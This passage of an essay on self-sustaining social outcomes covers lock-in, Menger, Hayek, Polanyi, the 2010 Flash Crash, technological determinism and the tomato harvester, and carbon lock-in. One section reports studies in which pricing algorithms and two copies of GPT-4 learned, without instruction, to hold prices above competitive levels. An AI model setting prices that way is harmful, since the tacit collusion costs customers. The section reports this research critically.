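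A temporary change in the rules is a stronger test. Suppose the council closes all shops on Sundays for two years and then lifts the ban. If each owner gains by opening whatever the others do, the shops will open again on the first Sunday. If they were locked in, they may well stay closed, because customers now come on Saturdays. Sweden relied on lock-in when it moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on 3 September 1967. Drivers needed help to change sides together, but after that each had good reason to stay on the right. The parents in Haifa who kept arriving late after the day-care centres dropped their fine look more like a case of lock-in, although they may just have learned that lateness had few consequences.

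To test for selection, one has to look at who owns the shops. The trade register may show that the families who once closed on Sundays have changed their behaviour and now open, or that they sold their shops to people willing to work seven days, which would be selection. Both can happen together, as in Marx's example, where some manufacturers adopt the new method and others go bankrupt.

A survey of the owners is also useful, but its results need careful interpretation. An owner who opens every Sunday can consistently support a law against it, because the law would bind her competitors too. If most owners answer this way, they are probably in the same position as the hotels. If most oppose the law, they may want things as they are, but selection may also have driven out the owners who minded most, and the survey would miss them.

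## Are markets that nobody directs a danger or an achievement?

The mechanisms that sustain unwanted outcomes can also sustain welcome ones, such as traffic that stays on one side of the road. Liberal thinkers have long argued that much of civilisation arose in this way, and that it works better because nobody controls it. They often cite the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson (1723–1816), who wrote in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". Friedrich Hayek later called such a pattern a *spontaneous order*.

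Ferguson's phrase describes harmful results, such as bank runs, as well as useful ones, such as languages, so anyone defending an undirected order also has to explain how it arises and what people gain from it. Carl Menger tried to explain how money arose, and Hayek explained what people gain from prices.

### Money without a founder

The Austrian economist Carl Menger asked why people give up useful goods for small metal discs that they can neither eat nor wear. Earlier writers had answered that a ruler introduced money or that people agreed to use it. In *On the Origins of Money* (1892), Menger objected that people would have remembered such a momentous decision, yet no reliable record of one existed.

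Barter requires two people who each want what the other has. Suppose a potter wants grain, a farmer wants a knife and a smith wants pots. No two of them can satisfy each other by trading directly, although all three would gain from a three-way exchange. Menger's solution starts from what he calls *saleableness*, the ease with which an owner can sell something at any time without accepting a poor price. Corn is very saleable, but the owner of astronomical instruments or Sanskrit manuscripts may have to wait a long time or take a loss. The potter is therefore better off accepting silver for her pots, even if she has no use for it, because the farmer is more likely to want silver than pots.

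A few shrewd traders accept silver first, and others copy them after seeing them prosper. Each new person who accepts silver makes it easier for everyone else to trade, so money becomes a useful case of lock-in. Nobody needs to think of the common good. Menger acknowledged that states later improved money by issuing reliable coins.

The economist R. A. Radford saw something similar as a prisoner of war in the Second World War. Cigarettes became money in his camp, and even prisoners who didn't smoke accepted them. But these prisoners already knew what money was, and it is much less certain that money first arose this way. The anthropologist Caroline Humphrey concluded in 1985 that nobody had ever described a society that lived purely by barter, and David Graeber argued in *Debt* (2011) that people kept accounts of what they owed one another long before they had coins. Menger's age of barter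 is therefore open to the same objection as a decision to create money, if the lack of records counts as evidence against one.

### Knowledge that no planner has

Hayek (1899–1992) thought that economists had misunderstood the problem an economy has to solve. If one person knew all the available resources and everything people wanted, finding the best use of them would be a problem of logic. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that nobody can have all this knowledge, because it exists only in scattered and often contradictory pieces. A shipper knows of a steamer about to leave half empty, and a manager knows of an idle machine. They cannot pass all this on to a central office as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality.

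People on the spot should therefore make the decisions, but they also need to know how their plans fit in with everyone else's. Hayek's answer is the price system, which he illustrates with tin. Suppose a mine closes and the price of tin rises from 100 to 120 a tonne. A toy maker who would pay at most 110 switches to another material, while a canner who would pay up to 130 keeps buying tin. The toy maker's orders may push up the price of the other material, so its users economise too. Nobody has to compare the value of toys with that of cans, and hardly anyone has to know about the mine. The adjustment would be the same if a new use for tin had made it scarce.

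Hayek calls this a "marvel", a word he says he chose to shock readers who take the price system for granted. He writes that the people whom prices guide "usually do not know why they are made to do what they do". Marx could have written this as a complaint, but Hayek considers it an advantage. If people cooperated only in ways that somebody could oversee, they would have to do without most of the knowledge they now use. Hayek therefore sees the problem as "how to dispense with the need of conscious control", whereas Marx hoped that people would one day regulate their production in common.

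Hayek did not claim that the price system was perfect. He thought that people had stumbled upon it and were still far from making the best use of it. His argument is also limited because what people will pay depends on what they have, so a rich man who wants grain for his racehorses can outbid a poor family that needs bread. Prices also leave out costs that fall on people outside the transaction, such as most of the pollution from the hotels' cabins on the lake.

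### Markets that states built

The economic historian Karl Polanyi (1886–1964) denied that the market economy was a spontaneous order. In *The Great Transformation*, Polanyi (1944) argued that the British state had built it on purpose and that "laissez-faire was planned". The cotton industry, later the showpiece of free trade, grew up with export subsidies and a ban on imported printed cottons. Enclosure laws turned common land into private property. From 1795, magistrates in much of the countryside topped up low wages in line with the price of bread. When Parliament ended this in 1834, workers without property had to take whatever wage they could get. Officials needed a large new bureaucracy to supervise these changes.

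Polanyi thought the wage subsidies had ruined rural workers by letting employers cut pay and by removing any reason to work well. The economist Mark Blaug argued in 1963 that magistrates had mostly introduced them because wages were already low. Blaug's argument undermines Polanyi's account of why rural workers were poor, but not his point that Parliament deliberately created a national labour market.

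Polanyi also argued that this market economy rested on a dangerous fiction. He defined a commodity as something people produce for sale, which labour, land and money are not. Labour is part of a person's life, land is another name for nature, and money comes from banks and governments. He called them *fictitious commodities* because a market economy has to treat them as if they were real ones. Unsold tin can stay in a warehouse until the price recovers, but an unemployed tin miner has to eat in the meantime. Polanyi believed that letting prices alone decide what happened to people, nature and money would destroy society, and that people had survived only by protecting themselves from the market.

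Polanyi's largest example is the international gold standard, under which governments promised to exchange their currencies for fixed amounts of gold. When a country had high unemployment, cheaper credit might create jobs, but it would also raise prices and hurt exports. Public works might help too, but a budget deficit could make people lose confidence in the currency. Either policy endangered the promise to pay in gold, so the central bank and the government held back, and wages had to fall instead. Polanyi describes nations under this system as "mere puppets in a show utterly beyond their control".

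This is an exaggeration even on his own evidence. Britain left the gold standard in 1931 and the United States in 1933, and both began to manage their currencies. Leaving had drawbacks, but a large state could leave on its own, so the gold standard may well fail the fourth test for second nature.

### Tin and tin miners

Liberals can accept much of Polanyi's history and still disagree with his conclusion. A law that protects property doesn't set the price of tin, just as a government that builds a road doesn't decide where people drive. But if markets depend on such laws, their success doesn't show that people can do without conscious control altogether, because somebody has to decide what people may own and which contracts the courts will enforce.

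Many liberals of Polanyi's time blamed economic crises on tariffs, unemployment benefits and trade unions, which they thought had prevented the market from solving its own problems. Polanyi complained that defenders of the market could always explain a failure by saying that nobody had applied their principles fully. This criticism is fair, but it also applies to him, because if people have always protected themselves from the market, nobody has ever seen a market destroy a society that lacked protection.

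The objection about fictitious commodities has a different weakness, which is that Hayek's argument works whether or not people produced a good for sale. If a hospital short of nurses raises their pay, nurses may move there from hospitals that need them less. Polanyi granted that the free labour market eventually benefited everyone financially. But his point about the miner still holds, because the same fall in wages that leads some miners to look for better work can make others lose their homes, especially if there is only one mine in the area.

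The two men were closer on policy than their theories suggest. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted limits on working hours and a guaranteed minimum of food, shelter and clothing. He objected to authorities fixing prices or telling people what to produce, because this destroys the information that prices carry. A guaranteed minimum lets a miner refuse the worst offers while leaving wages free to change.

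### The Flash Crash

Prices in electronic financial markets can change many times a second, and no authority sets them, so these markets should suit Hayek's argument well. On 6 May 2010 one of them briefly broke down: the market for the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before it. They also quote at length from the joint report by two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

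According to the SEC, the day had begun with bad news about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor started to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the value of its shares. It used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the next 13 minutes.

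The rule had a serious flaw because trading volume could rise without any new investors appearing. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume reached 20,000, the program would try to sell 1,800. According to the regulators' report, something like this happened. *High-frequency traders*, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings.

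By 2:45 buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. Prices fell more than 5 percent within minutes, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). An automatic safeguard then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, and when it resumed, prices steadied and began to recover. Meanwhile, the disruption had spread to individual shares and funds. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 of them took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

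CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's volume, and less than 9 percent of the volume while the program was selling. CME had an interest in showing that its market had worked properly, and the comparison is misleading because volume does not show how many contracts anyone was willing to keep. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the firms that trade in and out during the day never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, less than a tenth of the planned sale. Other buyers had to take the rest, and they would do so quickly only at a much lower price.

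The high-frequency traders did not start the crash, and Kirilenko and colleagues found that they kept trading in the same pattern as on the previous three days. Even on normal days, these traders tended to buy just before prices rose, often taking the last contracts on offer at the old price. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the traders had contributed to the crash by trading ahead of slower participants. *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes* (Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) is more critical. In the stock market crashes it covers, high-frequency traders made the falls worse, even when the exchange rewarded them for standing ready to trade, and slower traders did the buying. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* that the 2010 crash had "no one culprit".

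The crash exposes a weakness in Hayek's argument about tin. A canner doesn't need to know why tin has become more expensive, as long as it really is scarcer. But a trader who saw the E-mini fall could not tell whether the cause was terrible news or only a badly designed program, and needed to know before buying. The market recovered quickly after trading stopped for a few seconds, but trading stopped only because people at the exchange had designed the safeguard in advance.

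### Sellers that learn not to compete

Hayek's argument also assumes that sellers compete, and software that sets prices may learn to avoid competing. Emilio Calvano and three colleagues tested this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). In their simulations, two programs sold similar products and chose from 15 prices in each round. The programs had data on past prices but could not communicate, and nobody programmed them to cooperate. Each mostly chose the price that had worked best in the same situation, and occasionally tried another at random.

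Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome as (π − π<sub>N</sub>)/(π<sub>M</sub> − π<sub>N</sub>), where π is the programs' average profit, π<sub>N</sub> the profit under ordinary competition and π<sub>M</sub> the profit if they acted as a single monopolist. This is 0 for ordinary competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. The programs typically reached between 0.7 and 0.9, and about 0.56 when there were four sellers. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other did the same, and both then gradually returned to the higher level. Patient hotel owners could protect their lake in the same way, but here the cooperation hurts customers by keeping prices high.

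The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. If they changed prices once an hour, 400,000 rounds would take more than 45 years, and no real market stays the same for that long. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the simulated competitors might not behave like its real ones.

Evidence from German petrol stations suggests that the problem also occurs in real markets. Stephanie Assad and three colleagues studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes. In a 2020 version of the study, they estimated that the software raised profit margins by 9 percent on average, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted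 the software, but rose by 28 percent if both did. If the software had merely predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. Margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted it, which would fit a slow learning process.

Language models may not need as long to learn. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two copies of GPT-4 set prices against each other for 300 rounds. They told each copy to maximise its long-term profit and did not mention collusion, but prices still rose above the competitive level. Prices were lower when the instructions also reminded the models that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, so small differences in wording can matter a good deal.

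Competition law mainly prohibits agreements between firms, and in these cases there may be no agreement. But the cases do not fit the fourth test well. With only two sellers, either owner could overrule her software and keep her price low, but she has little reason to because both sellers profit from the high price. Their customers lose, and if both sellers charge the same, no single customer can avoid this by switching sellers.

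### When does an undirected market serve its participants?

The market for second-hand bicycles is close to what Hayek had in mind. Many sellers set their prices separately, and a buyer who dislikes an offer can keep looking or go without. If prices rise, people get old bicycles out of their cellars and sell them. The trade harms hardly anyone besides the buyers and sellers. An official who tried to set the right price for every bicycle would know less about them than their owners do.

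A tenant in a growing city can't do without a home while she waits for rents to fall, and she may lose her job if she moves away. Higher rents show builders that more flats are wanted and give them a reason to build, but this takes years and helps only if they can get land and permits. If a few landlords own most of the flats and use similar pricing software, rents may also rise when flats have not become scarcer.

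An undirected market therefore serves people best when they can refuse a bad offer, sellers compete, prices include most of the costs, and price changes usually reflect real changes in supply or demand. Governments and exchanges can often bring a market closer to these conditions without setting its prices. A charge for polluting the lake, income support for an unemployed miner, and a five-second pause in trading all leave buyers and sellers free to agree on a price.

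## Does technology develop beyond its makers' control?

Several twentieth-century writers thought that nobody can stop technology as a whole the way an exchange's staff, who control its computers, can stop trading for five seconds. The strongest version of this idea is *technological determinism*, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society must adapt to it.

### Methods that lead to more methods

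Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a French sociologist and historian of law, made a sweeping case in *The Technological Society* (1954) that technology develops beyond its makers' control. He wrote about *technique*, which includes every method people have worked out rationally and use because it is efficient. Filing systems and training plans for swimmers count as technique, as do turbines.

Ellul claimed that people don't really choose among techniques, because once somebody has found the method that works best, a firm or army that uses another will lose to its rivals. He also thought that technique augments itself, because each new method makes others possible and creates problems that people solve with still more methods. Cars, for example, led to traffic lights, breath tests and multi-storey car parks. The geologist Peter Haff later described the world's technology as a single system of this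 kind, the "technosphere".

The American sociologist William Ogburn (1923) had already argued in *Social change with respect to culture and original nature* that such growth should be expected, because inventors mostly combine existing things and a larger stock of inventions gives them more to work with. Ten devices can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190. Ogburn compared the process to compound interest, but only loosely, because people also lose some skills and inventions differ greatly in importance.

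If Ogburn is right, technique passes the third test for second nature, because it reproduces the conditions for its own growth. But someone has to pay for the research that shows which of the 190 pairs are useful. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom estimated in 2020 that keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip makers and governments could slow this progress by hiring fewer researchers, although a firm that did so alone would fall behind.

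Efficiency also explains less about which technologies people choose than Ellul supposed. The political theorist Langdon Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, describes how Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 in the 1880s on iron-moulding machines for his harvester factory in Chicago. The machines made worse castings than his skilled workers had, at a higher cost. But those workers had organised a union, and McCormick wanted to be rid of them. He stopped using the machines after three years, when the union was gone. Ellul could reply that the machines were an efficient way to break a union. But almost any choice is efficient for some purpose, so his claim would then explain very little.

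Ellul did not think the outcome was certain. In a foreword to the American edition, he wrote that his forecast would prove wrong if enough people recognised the threat and decided to assert their freedom.

### What people can make but not imagine

The German philosopher Günther Anders (1902–1992) worried more about the limits of imagination than about efficiency. He observed that people can bomb hundreds of thousands of others to death but cannot mourn them all. A 2024 essay in The Brooklyn Rail quotes his description of modern people as "inverted Utopians". He meant that people in the atomic age make things whose effects they cannot imagine, whereas ordinary utopians imagine a world they cannot make.

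This gap may explain why people calmly help to produce something that would horrify them if they could picture its use, but it doesn't show that they are unable to stop. The American government built the first atomic bombs on purpose, so the bombs fail the second test, although the arms race that followed may pass it. Anders pointed out that nobody can destroy the knowledge of how to build the bombs, and he concluded that the task of preventing their use will never end. But he also called for a "product strike", in which workers would refuse to make such weapons. This proposal makes sense only if production still depends on people who are able to refuse.

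### Drift and reverse adaptation

In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) tried to make sense of the idea that technology is out of control without giving machines a will. One of his explanations was *drift*, in which many people develop many technologies, each for a narrow purpose, and the effects combine in ways that nobody planned. For instance, families bought refrigerators to keep food fresh and cars to get to work. With both, they could shop once a week at a large store outside town, so the local grocer lost his customers and closed. Neighbours who still had no car then had a reason to buy one.

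Winner also described *reverse adaptation*, in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they have. For example, a school that has spent its budget on testing software may start to teach mainly what the software can mark.

The British scholar David Collingridge found a similar pattern in energy planning, which he called the "hedging circle". As Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), planners fear a shortage of electricity more than a surplus, so they forecast high demand and build large power stations. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply by using more. The forecast comes true, and the planners make another high one. Saving energy looks risky throughout, although it might have been cheaper.

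The hedging circle clearly sustains itself, but it doesn't always pass the fourth test. In Collingridge's day, one state-owned company generated nearly all the electricity in England and Wales. It could have changed its forecasts without waiting for anyone else, or the government could have told it to.

### The tomato harvester

Winner's best example of a technology with unintended results is a machine for picking tomatoes. Crews in California used to go through each field three or four times, taking the ripe fruit and leaving the rest to grow. From the late 1940s, researchers at the University of California developed a harvester that did the job in one pass by cutting the plants at the ground and shaking the tomatoes loose. Because the shaking bruised ordinary tomatoes, researchers also bred harder ones, which Winner describes as less tasty.

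Growers adopted the machine quickly. According to de la Peña (2013), about 60 harvesters picked roughly 1 percent of California's industrial tomatoes in 1963. Five years later, more than 1,450 picked 95 percent. At the end of 1964, the United States ended the Bracero programme, which had brought Mexican workers to American farms. This probably sped up adoption, because growers expected to be short of pickers.

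The harvester saved about $5 to $7 per ton, but it cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. Suppose, to keep the figures round, that a harvester costs $50,000, lasts five seasons and saves $10 in wages on every ton. It pays for itself if it picks at least 1,000 tons a season. A grower with 200 tons a season would save only $10,000 over five seasons and lose $40,000 on the purchase. If she keeps picking by hand, she has to compete with larger growers whose costs have fallen, much like Marx's manufacturer who still uses the old method.

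Winner reports that California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, although the harvest had grown substantially. By the late 1970s, mechanization had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. De la Peña describes how tomato growing also moved from small fields around Sacramento and Davis to the country near Fresno, which had the flat land and steady irrigation the mechanical harvester needed.

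Winner knew of nobody who had claimed that this was a plot. Two researchers who studied the case, William Friedland and Amy Barton, concluded that the inventors had not meant to concentrate the industry in fewer hands. Winner still thought that "the technological deck has been stacked long in advance". Agricultural research at public universities had tended for decades to favour large farm businesses, so a machine that suited them counted as a success, even if nobody meant to harm small growers.

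This is convincing for the small growers but less so for the pickers. In 1966, a university official told the California legislature that mechanization was one of the university's main research missions. *No Hands Touch the Land*, an article in the radical scientists' magazine *Science for the People*, quotes him and reports that public funds covered 93 percent of the $1.8 million spent on such projects each year. The magazine was hostile to the research, but its basic point is hard to dispute. Researchers built a tomato harvester so that growers would need fewer pickers, and pickers lost their jobs because it worked as planned.

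The decline in the number of growers is therefore the better candidate for second nature, because people caused it but apparently nobody intended it. Each large grower who bought a harvester gave the others a stronger reason to buy one, and no single grower could have stopped the change. The university and the state legislature had more power, since public money paid for much of the research. They could have supported a cheaper machine or helped small growers share one.

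California Rural Legal Assistance sued the university on behalf of farmworkers and others, arguing that it was spending taxes to benefit a few private interests. The university replied that accepting this argument would mean giving up all research with a practical use. A court ruled partly against the university in 1987, but an appeals court overturned the decision in 1989. According to The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts* (2021), the harvester also prompted a countermovement of small growers and supporters of local food.

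### Would somebody else have invented it?

Determinists also argue that if one inventor doesn't make something, another soon will. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, collected 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Four astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their descriptions of the telephone within hours of each other. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist, even though nobody can know it in advance. Kelly (2010) uses their list to make the same case and quotes their question: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

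Clancy argues in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list of independent discoveries can show that they happen, but not how often. In a 1966 survey of nearly 2,000 American academics, 1.2 percent said that somebody had beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 percent. A study of structural biology, where researchers register nearly every protein model before they publish it, found that 2.9 percent of the models involved independent discovery. Judging by official disputes over who had invented something first, the rate among American patent applications was only about 0.02 percent.

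Clancy then asks what would happen if the first discoverer gave up. Suppose there is a 3 percent chance each year that someone else will publish the idea. The chance that nobody does within 20 years is 0.97<sup>20</sup>, or about 54 percent. This assumes that all ideas are alike, and Clancy thinks researchers duplicate important ones much more often. Somebody else would almost certainly have invented the telephone without Bell, but the idea in an average patent or paper might not have reappeared for decades.

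Even an inevitable invention can have very different uses. Many entries in the 1922 list are scientific discoveries, such as the planet Neptune, which nobody had to put into use, but the electric railway depended on decisions about whether to use it. Los Angeles and Zurich both had electric trams in the early twentieth century, but Los Angeles closed its last line in 1963 while Zurich kept its network. Ogburn did not expect people to adopt every invention, and he listed the difficulty of spreading new ideas and the resistance of vested interests among the obstacles to change. An engineer somewhere may have been bound to build a tomato harvester, but that wouldn't have obliged a public university to pay for one that only large farms could afford.

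### How riders changed the bicycle

Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, two sociologists of technology, argued in 1984 that social groups shape even the basic design of a machine. They called their approach the *social construction of technology*, and their main example was the bicycle.

The fashionable bicycle of the 1870s had a huge front wheel with the pedals fixed to it. Each turn of the pedals moved the rider forward by the wheel's circumference, about 4.7 metres for a wheel 1.5 metres high. A bigger wheel was therefore faster, but the rider sat high above it and could easily fall over the handlebars. Athletic young men enjoyed the danger. Many women and older men thought the machine unsafe, and long skirts made it almost impossible to ride. Pinch and Bijker call these differing views of the same object *interpretive flexibility*. Each group also gave manufacturers different problems to solve.

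John Boyd Dunlop introduced the air-filled tyre in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists didn't mind vibration and laughed at the fat tyres, until riders who used them started to win races. The tyre then became a solution to a different problem, how to go faster. By the late 1890s, most makers had settled on a low bicycle with two wheels of similar size, a chain and air tyres. In 1879, the high bicycle had been one of several competing machines, and many riders preferred it, though in hindsight it can look like a primitive step towards the later design.

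The racers' change of mind also shows a limit to social influence. Cyclists could decide whether speed or comfort mattered more, but their preferences didn't determine which tyre was faster. Pinch and Bijker's history therefore refutes the claim that technology follows a single path, but it is consistent with the view that physical facts can rule out some paths.

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg gave this idea a political meaning. Engineers usually have several workable designs, so technical necessity alone can't decide between them. Feenberg thinks the interests of those in power often do. He cites American steamboats, whose boiler explosions killed or injured more than 5,000 people between 1816, when safety rules were first discussed, and 1852, when Congress imposed effective ones. Owners had objected to the expense of safer boilers. Afterwards, engineers treated thick walls and safety valves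 as part of what a boiler is, and few people remembered the fight to require them.

Feenberg argues that a requirement that looks purely technical may be an old political decision that people have forgotten. Such a requirement can protect people, as it did on the steamboats, but it can also hide a choice that harms them. Reformers can challenge it by showing that another design would work. They still have to get someone to build that design, and in a competitive market the first firm to pay for a safer boiler may lose business unless the law requires its competitors to do the same.

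### People who had no say

Winner answered the social constructivists in a 1993 article, "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty". He complained that they study the groups that influenced a design and neglect people who had no influence but must live with the result. He also said that they explain in detail how a technology arose and then lose interest in what it does to people.

A history of the tomato harvester could easily make this mistake and leave out the pickers, even though the machine put thousands of them out of work. Researchers, machine makers, canners and large growers all left records of what they wanted, but the pickers had no part in the design. Pinch and Bijker have a partial defence, because they did count women who could hardly ride the high bicycle as a relevant group. But those women were potential customers, which gave manufacturers a reason to listen to them.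 The pickers were not going to buy harvesters, so the machine's makers had no such reason to listen to them.

Winner's objection does not support technological determinism. If some people had no say because others had more power, then those others were making decisions about the technology, and the outcome could have been different.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge argued that when a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling).

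Technology becomes difficult to control because people arrange other things around it. Collingridge called this process *entrenchment*, and it is closely related to lock-in. Californian growers switched to the harder tomatoes that researchers had bred for the harvester, moved to flatter land and let their picking crews go. A grower who wanted to return to picking by hand would have needed workers who had since found other jobs or moved away.

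Winner made a similar point about timing in 1980, writing that people have by far the most choice when they first introduce a technology. One of his examples is a plan to run nuclear power stations on recycled plutonium, which terrorists could use to make a bomb. Watching the workers and tapping their telephones would seem outrageous before anyone builds such a system, but may seem prudent once plutonium is travelling around the country. The United States never widely adopted this fuel, which is one of several technologies that people have restrained.

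Collingridge's dilemma partly reconciles the two sides. Pinch and Bijker studied the bicycle in the years when makers and riders still disagreed about its design, while Ellul and Anders wrote about technologies that people had already built their lives and armies around. Both descriptions can be true of the same technology at different times. But the dilemma does not support Ellul's claim that people never have a real choice, because an entrenched technology may be hard to change but not impossible.

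Collingridge advised avoiding decisions that would be hard to correct. Suppose a region expects to need ten units of electricity. One large power station would supply them all for 100. Ten small ones would cost 12 each, or 120 in total, but the region can build them one at a time. Let *p* be the chance that the region turns out to need no more after five small stations. The expected cost of building small is then 120(1 − *p*) + 60*p*, or 120 − 60*p*. This is less than 100 whenever *p* is greater than one third, so the region may do better with small stations even though ten of them cost more than one large one.

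Collingridge saw obstacles besides entrenchment. Competing firms or countries may all try to improve the same technology and stop looking for alternatives. Experts may also defend the technology too confidently. In the 1930s, the findings of Robert Kehoe, a leading authority on lead, came to determine an incorrect limit for safe exposure.

Genus and Stirling think Collingridge deserves a closer reading than he usually gets. Writers on "responsible innovation", the view that researchers should consider the social effects of their work early and consult the public, often cite his dilemma but mostly neglect his proposals for keeping technologies flexible. They also focus more on scientists, funders and companies than on ordinary citizens. Other critics object that he separated technology too sharply from society, and that researchers can often influence a project midway, when they know more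 than at the start and can still change course.

Genus and Stirling also note that Collingridge wanted the people a technology affects to take part in decisions about it, but didn't explain how to identify them beforehand or how to give them influence over more powerful groups. For the tomato pickers, lack of influence was a bigger problem than lack of foresight. Anyone who knew what the harvester was for could have predicted that the pickers would lose their jobs, but the pickers had no vote on whether the university should build it.

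## Is climate change a case of second nature?

Tomato pickers lost their jobs because of what other people decided, but many technologies harm people through soil, water or air. Friedrich Engels, in *The Part played by Labour in the Transition from Ape to Man*, an essay he left unfinished in 1876, warned against taking too much pride in human victories over nature, because "for each such victory nature takes its revenge on us". People in Mesopotamia, Greece and Asia Minor cleared forests for fields and lost the moisture that the trees had held in the land. After Italians felled the pines on the southern slopes of the Alps, their mountain springs ran dry for most of the year and worse floods hit the plains in the rainy season.

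Nature's "revenge" is only a figure of speech, and some of Engels's science was wrong. He blamed potatoes for spreading scrofula, which is usually a form of tuberculosis. But he saw that people can cause such harm either because they don't foresee it or because they don't care. Those who cleared the forests of Mesopotamia "never dreamed" of what would follow. Spanish planters in Cuba burned forests for the ash, which fertilised one generation of very profitable coffee trees. In Engels's view, they didn't care that heavy rain would then wash the soil away. Better science might have helped the Mesopotamians, but the planters needed different incentives. Engels concluded that knowledge was not enough and that people had to overthrow capitalist production.

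Having no shareholders to satisfy did not stop Soviet planners from damaging the environment. They diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton, although some of their own experts expected the sea to shrink, and most of it has since dried up.

### Fossil fuels and the four tests

When people burn coal, oil and gas, they release carbon dioxide (CO2), which traps heat in the atmosphere. According to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), fossil emissions will be about 38.2 billion tonnes in 2026. Deforestation, peat fires and other changes in land use add 5.1 billion tonnes. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) points out that the total of 43.3 billion tonnes would be a record, and the air now contains 54 percent more CO2 than before industrialisation.

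Burning fossil fuels passes the first test for second nature, since the emissions would end if people stopped. It also passes the second, because people burned the fuels for heat, light and transport, not to warm the planet.

We can apply the fourth test using China, which produces 32 percent of fossil CO2 emissions, more than any other country. If it stopped tomorrow, the rest of the world would still emit about 26 billion tonnes a year from fossil fuels. The Global Carbon Project estimates that people can emit only another 150 billion tonnes of CO2 before warming reaches 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels. That will take about three and a half years at the current rate, and would take just under five without China's fossil emissions.

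A large country can still change what others do. Chinese factories have made solar panels cheap worldwide, which gives other countries a financial reason to burn less coal, apart from any concern for the climate. China can't stop the process alone, but it can weaken it a good deal.

The third test is harder to meet. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone, like a hotel owner who takes down her cabins to protect the lake. This helps explain why emissions are high, but it doesn't show that burning fuel today gives people new reasons to burn more tomorrow.

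### Carbon lock-in

Unruh (2000) gives such reasons in *Understanding carbon lock-in*. He applies the idea of lock-in to whole systems of technology and to the companies, laws and public agencies that have grown up around them.

Electricity systems grow much as in Collingridge's hedging circle, where new power stations lead people to use more electricity. Unruh adds that a larger system can also supply each unit more cheaply. Road networks grow in a similar way, because governments spend fuel taxes on better roads, which encourage people to drive more and pay more fuel tax.

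Neither loop requires fossil fuels, since a regulator could approve wind farms and electric cars can use the same roads. Early history partly explains why these systems came to use fossil fuels. In 1885 the petrol engine looked like the least promising way to power a car because it was noisier and more dangerous than steam or electricity. But petrol was a very cheap by-product of making kerosene, and steam cars lost a source of water when towns closed the horse troughs where drivers refilled them. Once petrol cars were ahead, mass production made them cheaper and better.

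Politics then helped keep fossil fuels in place. Fuel companies are few and can easily coordinate to resist a law that would harm them, whereas the people who would benefit from it are scattered around the world. Unruh cites a 1990s estimate that governments were subsidising fossil fuels by $200 billion a year, rather than taxing the damage as one would have expected. Seto, Davis and colleagues, in *Carbon Lock-In*, add that energy systems are especially likely to become entrenched because their equipment is expensive and lasts a long time.

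Unruh considers carbon lock-in persistent but not permanent, and argues that breaking it may take forces from outside the system (Unruh 2002). The war in Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz were such forces. Carbon Brief reports that oil emissions will probably fall by 1.9 percent in 2026, largely because of the war and the closure, and that total fossil emissions will probably fall by 0.4 percent. The margin of error for the total runs from a fall of 1.5 percent to a rise of 0.6 percent, so it may not fall at all. Glen Peters, one of the scientists behind the figures, warns that one year's drop is not a peak unless structural change drives it.

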